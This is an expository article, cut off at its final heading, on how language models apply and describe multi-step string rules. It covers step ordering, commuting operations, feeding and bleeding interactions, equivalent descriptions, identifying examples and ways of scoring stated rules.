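# How language models describe multi-step string rules: step order and omitted steps

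## Applying a multi-step string rule and stating it

A string is a sequence of characters, such as a word or a line of code. A multi-step string rule turns one string into another by applying several simple operations in a fixed order, such as replacing one letter with another, then deleting a letter, then reversing what remains. Programmers chain operations like these to clean up text, and historical linguists use ordered series of sound changes to describe how one language developed from another. Researchers also use such rules to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a computer can generate new rules without limit and check every answer exactly.

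A model can produce the right output when it applies a multi-step string rule to a new input, and it can describe the rule in words or code. But it might transform every string correctly and still describe the rule incorrectly, by leaving out a step, putting two steps in the wrong order, or merging several steps into one that does something else.

### Pipelines, steps and notation

A *pipeline* is a fixed sequence of operations in which each operation, or *step*, works on the output of the step before it and not on the original string. Here is one with three steps:

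1. Replace every a with b.
2. Delete every b.
3. Reverse the string.

On the input "cabd", the replacement gives "cbbd", the deletion leaves "cd", and the reversal gives "dc". One of the two deleted b's was in the input, and the other was originally an a. The pipeline therefore removes every a, although no single step deletes a's. Anyone who describes the steps as if they worked independently will get this wrong.

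Mathematicians write "first f, then g" as g(f(x)). The step written last, next to the x, is done first because the innermost bracket has to be worked out before the rest. If r stands for the replacement, d for the deletion and v for the reversal, the example is v(d(r(x))). Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used this nested form to test models on 25 string functions with meaningless names. To solve func_16(func_15('abc')), the model has to first apply func_15, which puts each character between angled quotation marks, and then func_16, which reduces any run of a repeated character to a single one. They graded difficulty by the number of nested functions, so the a-b-reverse pipeline would be Level 3.

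Other layouts list the steps in the order the computer carries them out, as the Python expression x.replace("a", "b").replace("b", "")[::-1] does for the same pipeline. English allows both orders. For example, "reverse the string after deleting the b's" mentions the later step first. The order of execution is what counts in a description, so a grader who looks only at the order of mention will mark some good descriptions wrong.

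Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write two-step tasks as a chain, x → f(x) → g(f(x)), which shows the intermediate result. One of their tasks drops the last letter of a word and then reverses the rest: responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser. Chains can also include steps that are not purely mechanical. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, built one that translates a Spanish word into English and then reverses it, so "hola" becomes "olleh".

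### Three ways of coming to hold a rule

The simplest way to give a model a rule is to state it in the prompt. A user types the three steps, adds "cabd", and asks for the output. A model can also be given the rule during training. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the source code of functions without showing them any worked examples of those functions, then asked for the outputs on given inputs. One piece of code could replace up to 100 worked examples, though the models ran the functions less reliably than when the code was in the prompt.

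A model given a description of a rule may still apply it incorrectly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told the model to assume yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions helped on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer.

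The second way is to show examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The user lists some pairs, such as "cabd" → "dc", "bead" → "de" and "face" → "ecf", and then gives a new string. The prompt doesn't include a description of any step, and the model's parameters don't change.

The third method is fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on many input-output pairs, which changes its parameters, and then question it with no examples in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes such a test with 19 numerical functions under random names. The training data contained only individual results, such as "f(19) is 6" for a function that divides by three and rounds down. After training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could often write a definition of the function, but it failed to learn some of the functions at all.

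Testing whether a model can state a rule that nobody stated to it requires examples, either in the prompt or in fine-tuning, because a model that has read "replace every a with b, delete every b, reverse" can repeat the sentence. The line between stated and unstated rules is not always sharp. Yuan and colleagues' model wrote worked solutions with each function's code in view, then trained on those solutions with the code removed from the prompts. The solutions may well have contained partial descriptions of the functions, so a good description from that model would be weaker evidence than one from a model that had seen only input-output pairs.

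There is also some evidence that models internally handle a rule they are told differently from one they are shown through examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) identified the 20 attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) that contributed most when a task was given as an instruction, and the 20 that contributed most when the same task was given as examples. The two sets had 7 heads in common in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and only 4 in those with 8 billion. The tasks were simple, such as naming a country's capital, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about models following written steps also apply to models that worked the steps out from examples.

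### Application and statement

*Application* means producing the right output for a new input, and *statement* means describing the rule in the model's own words. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, test these as separate tasks using the same examples. The model also receives a new input in the application task, but only the examples in the statement task. They found that four models often predicted outputs well but failed to recover the whole rule.

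Such a failure can be attributed to the model only if the examples determine the rule. If no example contains an a, the first step of the a-b-reverse pipeline has no effect on the data, and "delete every b, then reverse" is a reasonable answer. Liu, Wan and Liu therefore checked that their examples fitted only one of the allowed rules. Their rules sorted items by attributes with low, medium or high values and had no ordered steps.

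A model can give a correct output without a correct description of the rule, partly because many rules agree on any single input. For example, "Write the last letter, then the first" also turns "cabd" into "dc", though it has nothing to do with a's and b's. Testing on more inputs eliminates such accidental matches, but it does not show how the model gets its answers.

A model may, for instance, rely on the examples most similar to the new input. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gave models five examples of a hidden rule and asked either for the rule or for the output on a new case. In the string version with three elements, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 32 percent of the time and gave the right output 56 percent of the time. Models did better when one of the examples closely resembled the test case, which suggests that they were adjusting a known answer rather than applying a general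 rule. The models date from 2024 and each rule was a single operation, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current models or for multi-step rules. Still, any model that is given examples can use this method. If it has seen that "cabd" becomes "dc", it can guess that "cabe" becomes "ec" without working out what the rule does to a's and b's.

The model may also skip the intermediate results. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result f(x) in the internal states of models that had correctly computed g(f(x)). They sometimes found it, but in many other cases they found no sign of it, and the model seemed to go straight from x to the final answer. They had to leave the drop-a-letter-and-reverse task out of their main analysis because the small Llama model it focused on solved too few cases, so the finding applies to strings only by analogy.

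A language model can apply one procedure and describe another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, and learned to do sums separately.

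The case also shows that "correct" can mean two things. Carrying the 1 is a correct description of addition, and anyone who follows it will get the right sum and predict Claude's answer, but it is a false description of what happened inside Claude. The same two standards apply to string rules. "Replace, delete, reverse" may describe the function exactly even if the model never computes "cbbd" before producing "dc". Comparing outputs can show whether a stated rule omits a step of the function, but finding out whether the model performed that step requires evidence from inside the model.

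### What an incomplete description costs

Three kinds of error can spoil the statement of a pipeline:

- A *dropped step* is missing from the description, as in "delete every b, then reverse", which turns "cabd" into "dac".
- A *misordered step* stands in a place where it changes the result, as in "delete every b, replace every a with b, reverse", which gives "dbc".
- *Merged steps* appear as one, sometimes harmlessly ("delete every a and every b, then reverse") and sometimes not ("delete every ab, then reverse").

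The incorrect merged description gives the right answer on "cabd" but fails on "cad", where it leaves the "a" in place. The correct one gives the right answer on every input, so a description can differ from the original list of steps and still be correct.

Someone who uses a description that omits the step to predict the model's output will be wrong on every input that contains an a and right on all the others. Among four-letter strings made from a, b, c and d, the prediction fails on 175 out of 256, or 68 percent. Among four-letter strings drawn from the whole alphabet, with all letters equally common, it fails on about one in seven. In the second case, a few spot checks could easily miss the omission, and the user would go on trusting the description until an a turned up.

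Two recent studies measured what explanations are worth to someone in this position. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the answers for slightly different patients, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

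(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, and a score below 0 means it made prediction worse. All 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. But between about 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and included human predictors. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and model judges, and the weaker of the two model judges gained about twice as much as the stronger.

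These results make it hard to dismiss models' explanations as uninformative. They do not transfer directly to pipelines, because the models were explaining single answers, and outsiders had no sequence of steps to check the explanations against. With string rules, they can compare a model's explanation with the rule's steps.

### Direct and indirect evidence

A direct test would show a model examples of a multi-step string rule, confirm that it transforms new strings correctly, ask it to state the rule, and record which steps it drops, misorders or merges. No published study appears to have done exactly this, though existing work covers parts of it.

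Some researchers test how well models apply real pipelines but never ask for a description. Others ask only for the steps. In *PBEBench* (2025), a test of programming by examples, the model is given input strings with their outputs and has to write an ordered sequence of replacements that turns the inputs into the outputs. A third group compares applying a rule with stating it, but uses rules that have no ordered steps. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) was an early example and used rules for classifying text, such as "contains the word 'lizard'".

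| Study | Kind of rule | Ordered steps | Tests application | Tests statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Nested string functions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | Two-step tasks, one on strings | Yes | Yes | No |
| *PBEBench* | Sequences of string replacements | Yes | No | Yes, as code |
| Li and colleagues | Single operations on lists and strings | No | Yes | Yes |
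| Liu, Wan and Liu | Conditions on attributes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sherburn and colleagues | Single rules for classifying text | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Connecting the Dots* | Mostly simple numerical functions | No | Yes | Yes |

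## When the order of the steps changes the result

Two steps f and g *commute* if swapping them never changes the output, that is, if g(f(x)) = f(g(x)) for every string x. A single string on which the outputs differ proves that the steps do not commute. Proving that they do commute requires an argument about how the steps work, because even if the outputs agree on many strings, they could differ on an untested one. A description can list commuting steps in either order, since both orders give the same function.

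### Pairs that commute and pairs that do not

Reversing a string and shifting every letter one place along the alphabet (a to b, b to c, and z round to a) give the same result in either order. Shifting "cab" gives "dbc", and reversing that gives "cbd". Reversing first gives "bac", and shifting that also gives "cbd". This holds for any string, because how a letter is shifted doesn't depend on its position, and where it moves in the reversal depends only on its position. In a string of n letters, place i of the output always holds the shifted form of the letter that started in place n + 1 − i. No set of examples could therefore reveal which step came first in the pipeline as it was written.

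The argument applies to any letter-for-letter substitution combined with any fixed rearrangement of positions. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on both kinds of step, using strings of six symbols. When the networks had to give the final answer without writing the intermediate string, they could handle all 625 pairings of a substitution with a rearrangement after training on 250 of them. With chains of up to five substitutions, they failed on new chains even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. The researchers suspect that the pairings were easier because one step acts on values and the other on positions. They also point out that a network that computes F in an early layer and G in a later one can do F then G in a single pass, but may be unable to do G then F unless it learns a second copy of one of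 them. This doesn't matter for a pair that commutes, because either order gives the right answer.

The order of reversing and rotating can change the result. Rotating "abcd" left moves the first letter to the end and gives "bcda", and reversing that gives "adcb". Reversing first gives "dcba", and rotating that left gives "cbad". However, rotating "dcba" right, which moves the last letter to the front, also gives "adcb". This works for every string because both methods leave the first letter in front, with the remaining letters reversed behind it. So "reverse, then rotate right" is a correct description of a pipeline that rotates left and then reverses, even though the description puts the reversal first and the pipeline contains no rotation to the right.

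The incorrect version, "reverse, then rotate left", puts every letter two places away from where it belongs. The error doesn't show in strings of one or two letters, or in a string like "abab", which stays the same when its letters shift two places.

The order also matters when one step replaces a with b and the other deletes b. If the replacement comes first, "cab" becomes "cbb" and then "c". If the deletion comes first, "cab" becomes "ca" and then "cb". The two orders give different results on every string that contains an a and the same result on all others. A description that drops the replacement fails on exactly the same strings as one that reverses the steps, so a grader who only counts wrong predictions cannot distinguish the two errors. The wrong outputs do differ. If the correct rule replaces first, a description that drops the replacement predicts "ca" for "cab", while one that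 reverses the steps predicts "cb".

Reversal commutes with replacing one letter by another, for the same reason that it commutes with the shift, but not with replacing "ab" by "x". The replacement turns "cab" into "cx", which reverses to "xc", but reversing first gives "bac", which contains no "ab" to replace. A writer who states the reversal first must also reverse the pattern and write "replace 'ba' by 'x'".

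Swapping a replacement and a reversal can change the result even when the pattern being replaced reads the same in both directions. Python's replace function works from left to right, so replacing "aa" with "x" turns "aaa" into "xa", and reversing that gives "ax". Reversing "aaa" first changes nothing, and the replacement then gives "xa". Both orders give the same result on "aab" and on "caad", so a person who checked only those strings would miss the difference.

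### Feeding, bleeding and the counter-orders

Linguists have studied this problem since the 1960s, because the sound rules of a language often affect one another. The standard terms go back to Paul Kiparsky's work of 1968 and 1971. Baković and Blumenfeld (2024), in *Process interactions*, give exact definitions for two rules P and Q and an input x:

- P *feeds* Q if Q has no effect on x itself but does have an effect on P(x). P has created something for Q to act on.
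- P *bleeds* Q if Q would change x but has no effect on P(x). P has removed what Q needed.

If Q applies first, P acts too late to enable it (*counter-feeding*) or block it (*counter-bleeding*). The table traces one pair of string rules for feeding and another for bleeding, each in both orders.

| Interaction | First step | Second step | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Replace a with b | Delete every b | ca → cb → c |
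| Counter-feeding | Delete every b | Replace a with b | ca → ca → cb |
| Bleeding | Delete every b | Replace a with x if b follows | cab → ca → ca |
| Counter-bleeding | Replace a with x if b follows | Delete every b | cab → cxb → cx |

The counter-orders leave outputs that seem to break the rules. Counter-feeding leaves a b in the output although one of the steps deletes every b, and counter-bleeding leaves an x without the b that caused it. Linguists call such results *opaque*. *A formal typology of process interactions* (Baković and Blumenfeld, 2024) gives an example based on Polish. One rule turns o into u before certain voiced consonants at the end of a word, and another makes final consonants voiceless. The word for "crib" has an o and a b in its underlying form, but speakers pronounce it with u and p. Because p is voiceless, it could not have triggered the vowel change, so the vowel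 rule must come first.

Opacity matters when a description lists two steps without giving their order, as in "a's become b's, and b's disappear". A reader might apply both steps to the original string at once, which turns "ca" into "cb". As Baković and Blumenfeld explain, simultaneous application reproduces counter-feeding and counter-bleeding but cannot reproduce feeding or bleeding, because neither rule applies to the other's output. Another reader might keep applying the rules until nothing changes, which turns "ca" into "c". Repeated application reproduces feeding but cannot reproduce counter-feeding. For the bleeding pair, the result depends on which rule the reader applies first. The same unordered description can therefore be right or wrong about a pipeline, depending on how the reader applies it.

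*Opacity and Ordering* (Baković 2011) compares two proposals by Kiparsky about which rule orders are natural. In 1968, Kiparsky proposed that languages drift towards orders in which both rules apply, which favours feeding and counter-bleeding. In 1971, he proposed instead that they drift towards orders whose results are not opaque, which favours feeding and bleeding, and argued that opaque rules are harder to learn. Both proposals favour feeding over counter-feeding, but they differ on bleeding and counter-bleeding. If either bias carried over to language models, models that misorder steps would tend to err towards the favoured order.

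The same two rules can interact differently on different inputs. If one rule reverses the string and the next replaces "ab" with "x", reversal feeds the replacement on "cba", where it creates an "ab", and bleeds it on "cab", where it destroys one. Baković traces a similar pair of invented sound rules through four words. The first rule feeds the second in one word and bleeds it in another, and their order makes no difference in the other two. It is therefore safer to ask which inputs a pair interacts on than to give the pair a single label.

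Some pairs whose order matters fall outside the four classic types. Rotation neither creates nor removes anything for reversal to act on, at least when all the letters are different, yet swapping the two steps changes the result. Baković and Blumenfeld describe a comparable case based on Palestinian Arabic, in which one rule inserts a vowel into "katabt" ("I wrote") and another places the stress. Both rules apply in either order, but the stress falls on the second syllable if the stress rule goes first and on the first syllable if the vowel rule goes first. A grader who looks only for feeding and bleeding would miss pairs like these, but would find them with the basic test of whether the two orders ever give different outputs.

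### Why a pipeline fixes only part of its order

If two neighbouring steps commute, swapping them leaves the function unchanged. Repeating such swaps can produce many different lists of the same steps, all of them correct. These are exactly the lists that keep every non-commuting pair in its original order. This requirement defines a *partial order*, which fixes the order of some pairs of steps and leaves the others open.

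In the pipeline "replace a with b, delete every b, reverse", the reversal can happen at any point without changing the result, but the replacement must come before the deletion. Three of the six possible orders meet this requirement. For example, starting with the reversal turns "cabd" into "dbac", then "dbbc", then "dc", the same result as the original order.

A longer pipeline shows how to work this out with a graph. Take these five steps:

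1. Replace every a with b.
2. Delete every b.
3. Reverse the string.
4. Replace every e with f.
5. Replace every "cd" with "x".

To draw the graph, write each step as a point and draw an arrow from the earlier to the later step of every pair that does not commute:

```
replace a with b  →  delete b  →  replace "cd" with "x"  ←  reverse

replace e with f
```

The deletion has an arrow to the "cd" step because removing the b from "cbd" creates a "cd". The reversal also has an arrow to that step because it turns "dc" into "cd". Replacing e with f has no arrows, since no other step depends on e or f.

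On "edbac", the listed order gives "edbbc", "edc", "cde", "cdf" and finally "xf". The order 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 also ends in "xf", after "cabde", "cabdf", "cbbdf" and "cdf". Of the 120 ways to order the five steps, 15 respect all three arrows. Each of the other 105 gives a wrong output for at least one of the inputs "a", "dc" and "dbc", whose correct outputs are the empty string, "x" and "x". A grader that accepted only the listed order would mark 14 of the 15 correct orders as errors.

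The *PBEBench* problem generator records such a graph, labelled with the four interactions, for every sequence of replacements it creates.

A statement that names every step and follows every arrow is certain to be correct. One that reverses an arrow is usually wrong, but it can still be correct if a later step erases the difference. Suppose a pipeline replaces a with b, then b with c, then c with b. The first two steps do not commute, since they turn "a" into "c" in this order and into "b" in the reverse order. But the last step turns any c into b, so the whole pipeline turns every a, b and c into b whichever of the first two steps runs first.

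Baković warns that the usual definitions of feeding and bleeding, which cover two rules at a time, become imprecise with three or more. Baković and Blumenfeld suggest treating all the steps except the first or the last as one combined step, which reduces the problem to a pair. The graph is a good way to find suspect pairs when grading a description, but a step is misordered only if its position changes the output of the whole pipeline.

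### Order of mention and order of execution

Before checking a description against the graph, a grader must work out the order in which its steps are executed, which may differ from the order in which they are mentioned. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduces SCAN, an artificial language for testing neural networks. Its 13 words combine into 20,910 commands, each of which stands for exactly one sequence of actions. "Walk and jump" means walking and then jumping, but "after" reverses the order, so "walk after jump" means jumping and then walking. Likewise, "jump opposite left after walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over, then turning left twice and jumping.

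"Delete every b after replacing every a with b" turns "ca" into "c", but a grader who ignored the "after" would expect "cb". Such a grader could also accept a wrong description that lists the steps in their original order but joins them with "after".

SCAN is simpler than a string pipeline in two ways. First, the parts of a SCAN command do not act on each other's results. Their actions appear side by side in the output, so a wrong order is normally obvious at once, whereas a misordered pipeline can give correct outputs on many inputs. Second, SCAN's grammar allows at most one "and" or "after" in a command. A description of three steps needs two of these words, which makes the English ambiguous. For example, "Replace a with b and delete every c after replacing b with c" can mean replacing b with c first, which turns "a" into "b", or doing so between the other two steps, which turns "a" into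 an empty string. A numbered list or code avoids the ambiguity, but a grader who gets ordinary prose may have to try both readings.

### How people and a trained network handle the four interactions

Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024), in *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, tested all four interactions with pictures of cars instead of strings. In an online game, each unit of a car factory made one change to a car, but only if the car met a condition. For example, one unit might add an oval window to a car that had none, and another might paint windows green. If the window is added first, it gets painted, which is feeding. In the reverse order it stays unpainted, which is counter-feeding.

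Of 196 people who answered a screening survey, 117 scored above 90 percent and took part. Each participant learned three units by watching nine cars go through each one, then built the output for three test cars per unit. The screen then showed two units in a row and a new car, and the participant had to build the car that would come out. Each person did this for eight cars in each of the four conditions, without feedback but with the earlier examples still available.

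People got 95.4 percent of the single-unit trials right and 86.8 percent of the two-unit trials. The single-unit trials came with feedback and up to three attempts, so the drop is not a clean measure of how hard it is to combine steps. Accuracy ranged only from 85.8 percent for feeding to 88.8 percent for counter-bleeding. None of the differences between interactions was statistically significant, and neither of Kiparsky's proposed biases appeared.

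The mistakes followed a pattern, however. The most common was to apply only one of the two units, or to apply both in the wrong order. In feeding trials, some participants added the window and left it unpainted. In counter-feeding trials, some added a green window, as if the units were in the opposite order. These are errors in applying the units, though they resemble the omitted and misordered steps of a bad description. The participants could see which units to use and in what order, and Zhou and colleagues did not ask them to describe anything.

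The researchers then trained a small transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models, on 50,000 practice problems. Each problem introduced two new functions through examples and asked for the results of applying them separately and in both orders. The researchers wanted the network to combine functions that weren't in its training problems, and it was right about 98 percent of the time on such functions. On the cars and functions from the human experiment, the network was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 85.7 percent for people.

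To make the network's errors more like people's, Zhou and colleagues trained it further on participants' answers to other function sets and on 2,000 artificial problems in which the order of the functions was occasionally wrong. It then predicted people's answers better, and its accuracy rose to 88.6 percent despite the errors in this training data.

| Interaction | People, all trials | Network, new functions | Network, human trials | Network, human trials after further training |
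|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 85.8% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| Counter-feeding | 86.3% | 98.0% | 80.1% | 88.7% |
| Bleeding | 86.3% | 97.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Counter-bleeding | 88.8% | 97.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |

The network shows that a standard architecture can learn to apply two steps in the right order without a built-in mechanism for rules. This is weak evidence about large language models, which learn from general text, and no evidence of whether a model could describe that order.

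During the network's initial training, feeding was the hardest of the four interactions to learn and counter-feeding the easiest. Zhou and colleagues expected this, because feeding requires both functions to take effect whenever the input is valid, while the other conditions sometimes require only one. If a car has no window to paint, someone who skips the painting step in "paint, then add a window" will still build the right car. Similarly, on the string "ca", a model that skips the deletion in "delete every b, then replace a with b" still gives the correct "cb". A high score on such inputs does not show that the model applies both steps.

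## When two descriptions are equally right, and how descriptions are scored

Two descriptions are *equivalent* if they give the same output on every allowed input. They can differ in wording, number of steps and step order. Equivalence depends on which inputs are allowed. For example, "Delete every b, then reverse" is normally a wrong description of the a-b-reverse pipeline, but it is correct if the strings never contain an a, because there is then nothing to replace.

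The table shows what five statements of that pipeline do to "cabd". The correct output is "dc".

| Statement | What happens to "cabd" | Relation to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every a and every b, then reverse | cd → **dc** | Equivalent, with two steps merged |
| Reverse, replace every a with b, delete every b | dbac → dbbc → **dc** | Equivalent, in another order |
| Delete every b, then reverse | cad → **dac** | Wrong: drops the replacement |
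| Replace every a with b, then reverse | cbbd → **dbbc** | Wrong: drops the deletion |
| Delete every b, replace every a with b, reverse | cad → cbd → **dbc** | Wrong: misorders two steps |

The first two statements are equivalent to the pipeline because they also remove every a and every b and reverse what is left. The string "cabd" alone rules out the other three.

### When it is safe to merge steps or leave them out

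"Delete every a and every b" works because each a becomes a b and is then deleted, each b is deleted, and every other letter stays as it is. A writer can merge any series of steps that treat each letter by itself by following each letter of the alphabet through all the steps and writing down only the final result.

Merging two steps goes wrong when the writer looks only at the original letters. "Replace a with b, then replace b with c" turns "ab" into "bb" and then "cc", so the correct merged step is "replace every a and every b with c". If the writer instead merges the steps as "a's become b's and b's become c's", a reader who makes both changes at once will turn "ab" into "bc".

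Steps that depend on neighbouring letters are harder to merge. "Delete every b, then replace 'cd' with 'x'" turns "cbd" into "x", although "cd" appears only after the b is deleted. An equivalent single step is "replace a c and a later d with x if there is nothing but b's between them, and delete all other b's", which is longer than the two steps it replaces.

Some steps cancel each other out. "Reverse, delete every b, reverse" is equivalent to "delete every b", so a description that leaves out both reversals is correct, while one that leaves out only one is wrong on most strings. A grader therefore can't just count missing steps. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for testing descriptions of functions, contains 1,000 string functions, 70 percent of them combinations of simpler operations. It avoids the simplest cases of cancellation by excluding pairs of operations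 that give back the original string. But a step can also be redundant without cancelling anything, like the second deletion in "delete every b, reverse, delete every b".

Researchers can mistake a near match for an equivalent description. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a rule for strings of a's and b's that changes an a to b whenever the letter before it is b. The paper says that a longer version, which changes an a to b whenever the two letters before it are "ab" or "bb", encodes the same function. But the two versions disagree on every string that begins with "ba", and only on those. For example, the short version turns "ba" into "bb", while the long one leaves it unchanged because only one letter comes before the a.

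A finite set of tests can miss such a difference, as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out. But if the allowed strings are short, a computer can try them all. For example, there are only 1,364 strings of one to five letters made from a, b, c and d.

### Examples that identify the rule

A *distinguishing input* for two candidate rules is one on which they give different outputs. A set of examples is *identifying* if only one allowed function fits all of them. Even an identifying set can't show which of several equivalent descriptions the experimenter had in mind, because they all fit the examples equally well.

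Suppose a model sees these examples of the a-b-reverse pipeline:

- "bcd" → "dc"
- "dbcb" → "cd"
- "cdb" → "dc"

None of the inputs contains the letter "a", so the examples also fit the version that deletes before replacing and the version with no replacement.

Adding "cabd" → "dc" rules out both wrong versions. If the only allowed steps are the three in the pipeline, used in any order and any number of times, this one example is identifying, because those steps can produce only ten different functions and each gives a different output for "cabd". If other steps are allowed, more rules fit the examples. For example, "delete every 'ab', delete every b, reverse" fits all four but turns "cad" into "dac" instead of "dc". Whether a set of examples is identifying therefore depends on which rules are allowed.

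If two different programs agree on every input a source produces, no amount of data from that source can separate them, as *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (2021) points out. A generator that never produces the letter a can't reveal the replacement, and one that produces only palindromes made from c and d can't reveal the reversal. Random strings eventually work, but often slowly. If five four-letter strings are drawn at random from the whole alphabet, there is a 46 percent chance that none contains an a.

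Real tasks have the same problem. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of automatic program generation, calls ambiguity the main obstacle to learning programs from examples. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" becomes "State: Minnesota". The rule could be to copy the second word or to copy everything between the comma and the bracket. "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" distinguishes the two, because copying the second word gives "State: New".

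Lee and colleagues also have a method for choosing such inputs. A language model writes many candidate programs, and a computer discards those that do not fit the known examples and runs the rest on the available inputs. For each input, the computer counts how many candidates even the least informative answer would eliminate, and it picks the input with the highest count. A second model then chooses among the candidates' outputs for that input, and the computer discards the programs that gave a different output. The process repeats until all the remaining programs give the same outputs.

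Here is the calculation for the correct pipeline and the three wrong statements in the table:

| Input | Correct pipeline | No replacement | No deletion | Wrong order | Fewest candidates eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bcd | dc | dc | dcb | dc | 1 |
| ca | c | ac | bc | bc | 2 |
| cabd | dc | dac | dbbc | dbc | 3 |

The method would choose "cabd", which leaves only one candidate whatever the answer is. When the pipeline is known, it supplies the right answer, so the experimenter doesn't need the second model.

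A person can also look for the condition that makes two rules disagree. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a system that finds such conditions for photo-editing programs and turns them into multiple-choice questions for the user. For one pair of programs, the condition is that Alice is not smiling but someone else is. The a-b-reverse pipeline and the version with no replacement disagree whenever the string contains an a.

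For some families of rules, a certain set of examples is provably enough to identify the rule. In the simplest family in *InductionBench*, the output for each letter depends only on that letter and a fixed number of letters before it. If it depends on k letters in all, the outputs for every string of up to k letters are enough. For k = 2 and an alphabet of a and b, there are six such strings: a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. The guarantee depends on knowing that the rule belongs to the family, so Hua and colleagues tell the model the family, the value of k and the alphabet. The guarantee doesn't cover pipelines that reverse the string, because the first letter of the output then depends on the last letter of the input.

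### Right about the function, or right about the model

Even when the examples identify the function, a grader has to decide whether to check a statement against the function or against the steps the model carried out. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 correctly described addition, but not what happened inside the model.

If a model turns "cabd" into "dbc" and gives the description "delete every b, replace every a with b, reverse", the description is wrong about the pipeline but may accurately describe the model's own mistake.

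The experimenter's list of steps is a third thing, which graders can easily confuse with the other two. A model that has seen only examples cannot know whether the experimenter removed the a's directly or turned them into b's first. Marking it down for answering "delete every a and every b" penalises it for not guessing something it could not have learned from the examples. The penalty makes more sense if the prompt stated the three steps and asked the model to repeat them.

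Most of the scoring methods below compare the statement with the correct rule, and one compares it with the model's behaviour. None of them involves examining the model's internals.

### Comparing a statement with a reference

The cheapest method is to measure how closely a statement resembles a correct description that someone has written in advance. The simplest version counts shared words: double the number of words the two texts share, divided by the total number of words in both. Take this as the reference:

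"Replace every a with b, delete every b, reverse the string."

The misordered statement "delete every b, replace every a with b, reverse the string" contains exactly the same words as the reference, so it scores 1. The correct statement "delete every a and every b, then reverse the string" scores lower. It shares 8 words with the reference, and the two texts have 21 words in total, so its score is 2 × 8/21, or 0.76.

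More advanced measures compare the meanings of words in context. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, used one called BERTScore in an early test of whether models could describe a task. They gave models five examples of each of 24 tasks, such as making a noun plural, and asked for the instruction behind them. They compared each answer with correct instructions written by people and kept the highest score. OpenAI's original GPT-3 often wrote something like "Write an output for every input", which fits any task but still gained points because it looked like an instruction.

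A more flexible method is to give a language model the correct rule, the statement and a rubric, and ask it for a score. The results depend heavily on what the judge is given. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of model-written texts, tested whether a judge preferred the same text in a pair as people did. On its end-to-end writing task, the judge agreed with people 92 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 72 percent without the rubric and to 56 percent without a reference text, not far above chance. These figures don't carry over to string rules, because the judges were assessing writing, which has no exact right answer.

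Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had a model score stated rules in HERO'S JOURNEY, a set of adventure-game tasks with hidden rules. The model's scores agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But the scale ran only from 0 to 2, with 1 for a partly correct rule, so it can't distinguish a dropped step from a misordered one.

Scoring a description of a pipeline also requires judging whether the two are equivalent, which is difficult for models. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* covers the task of deciding whether two programs always give the same output, and reports that models are brittle when the code is rewritten in simple ways. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) tests nine models on similar questions, and its prompt tells them to reason about what the programs do rather than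 how similar they look. A judge that went by appearance could easily mark "delete every a and every b" as missing a step.

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) criticizes both methods for assuming that a correct answer will resemble the reference. It studies scientific hypotheses, where nobody may have written down the correct answer yet. With string rules the correct answer is known, but the assumption still fails because a correct statement can look quite different from the reference and a wrong one can look almost the same.

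### Running the stated rule on new inputs

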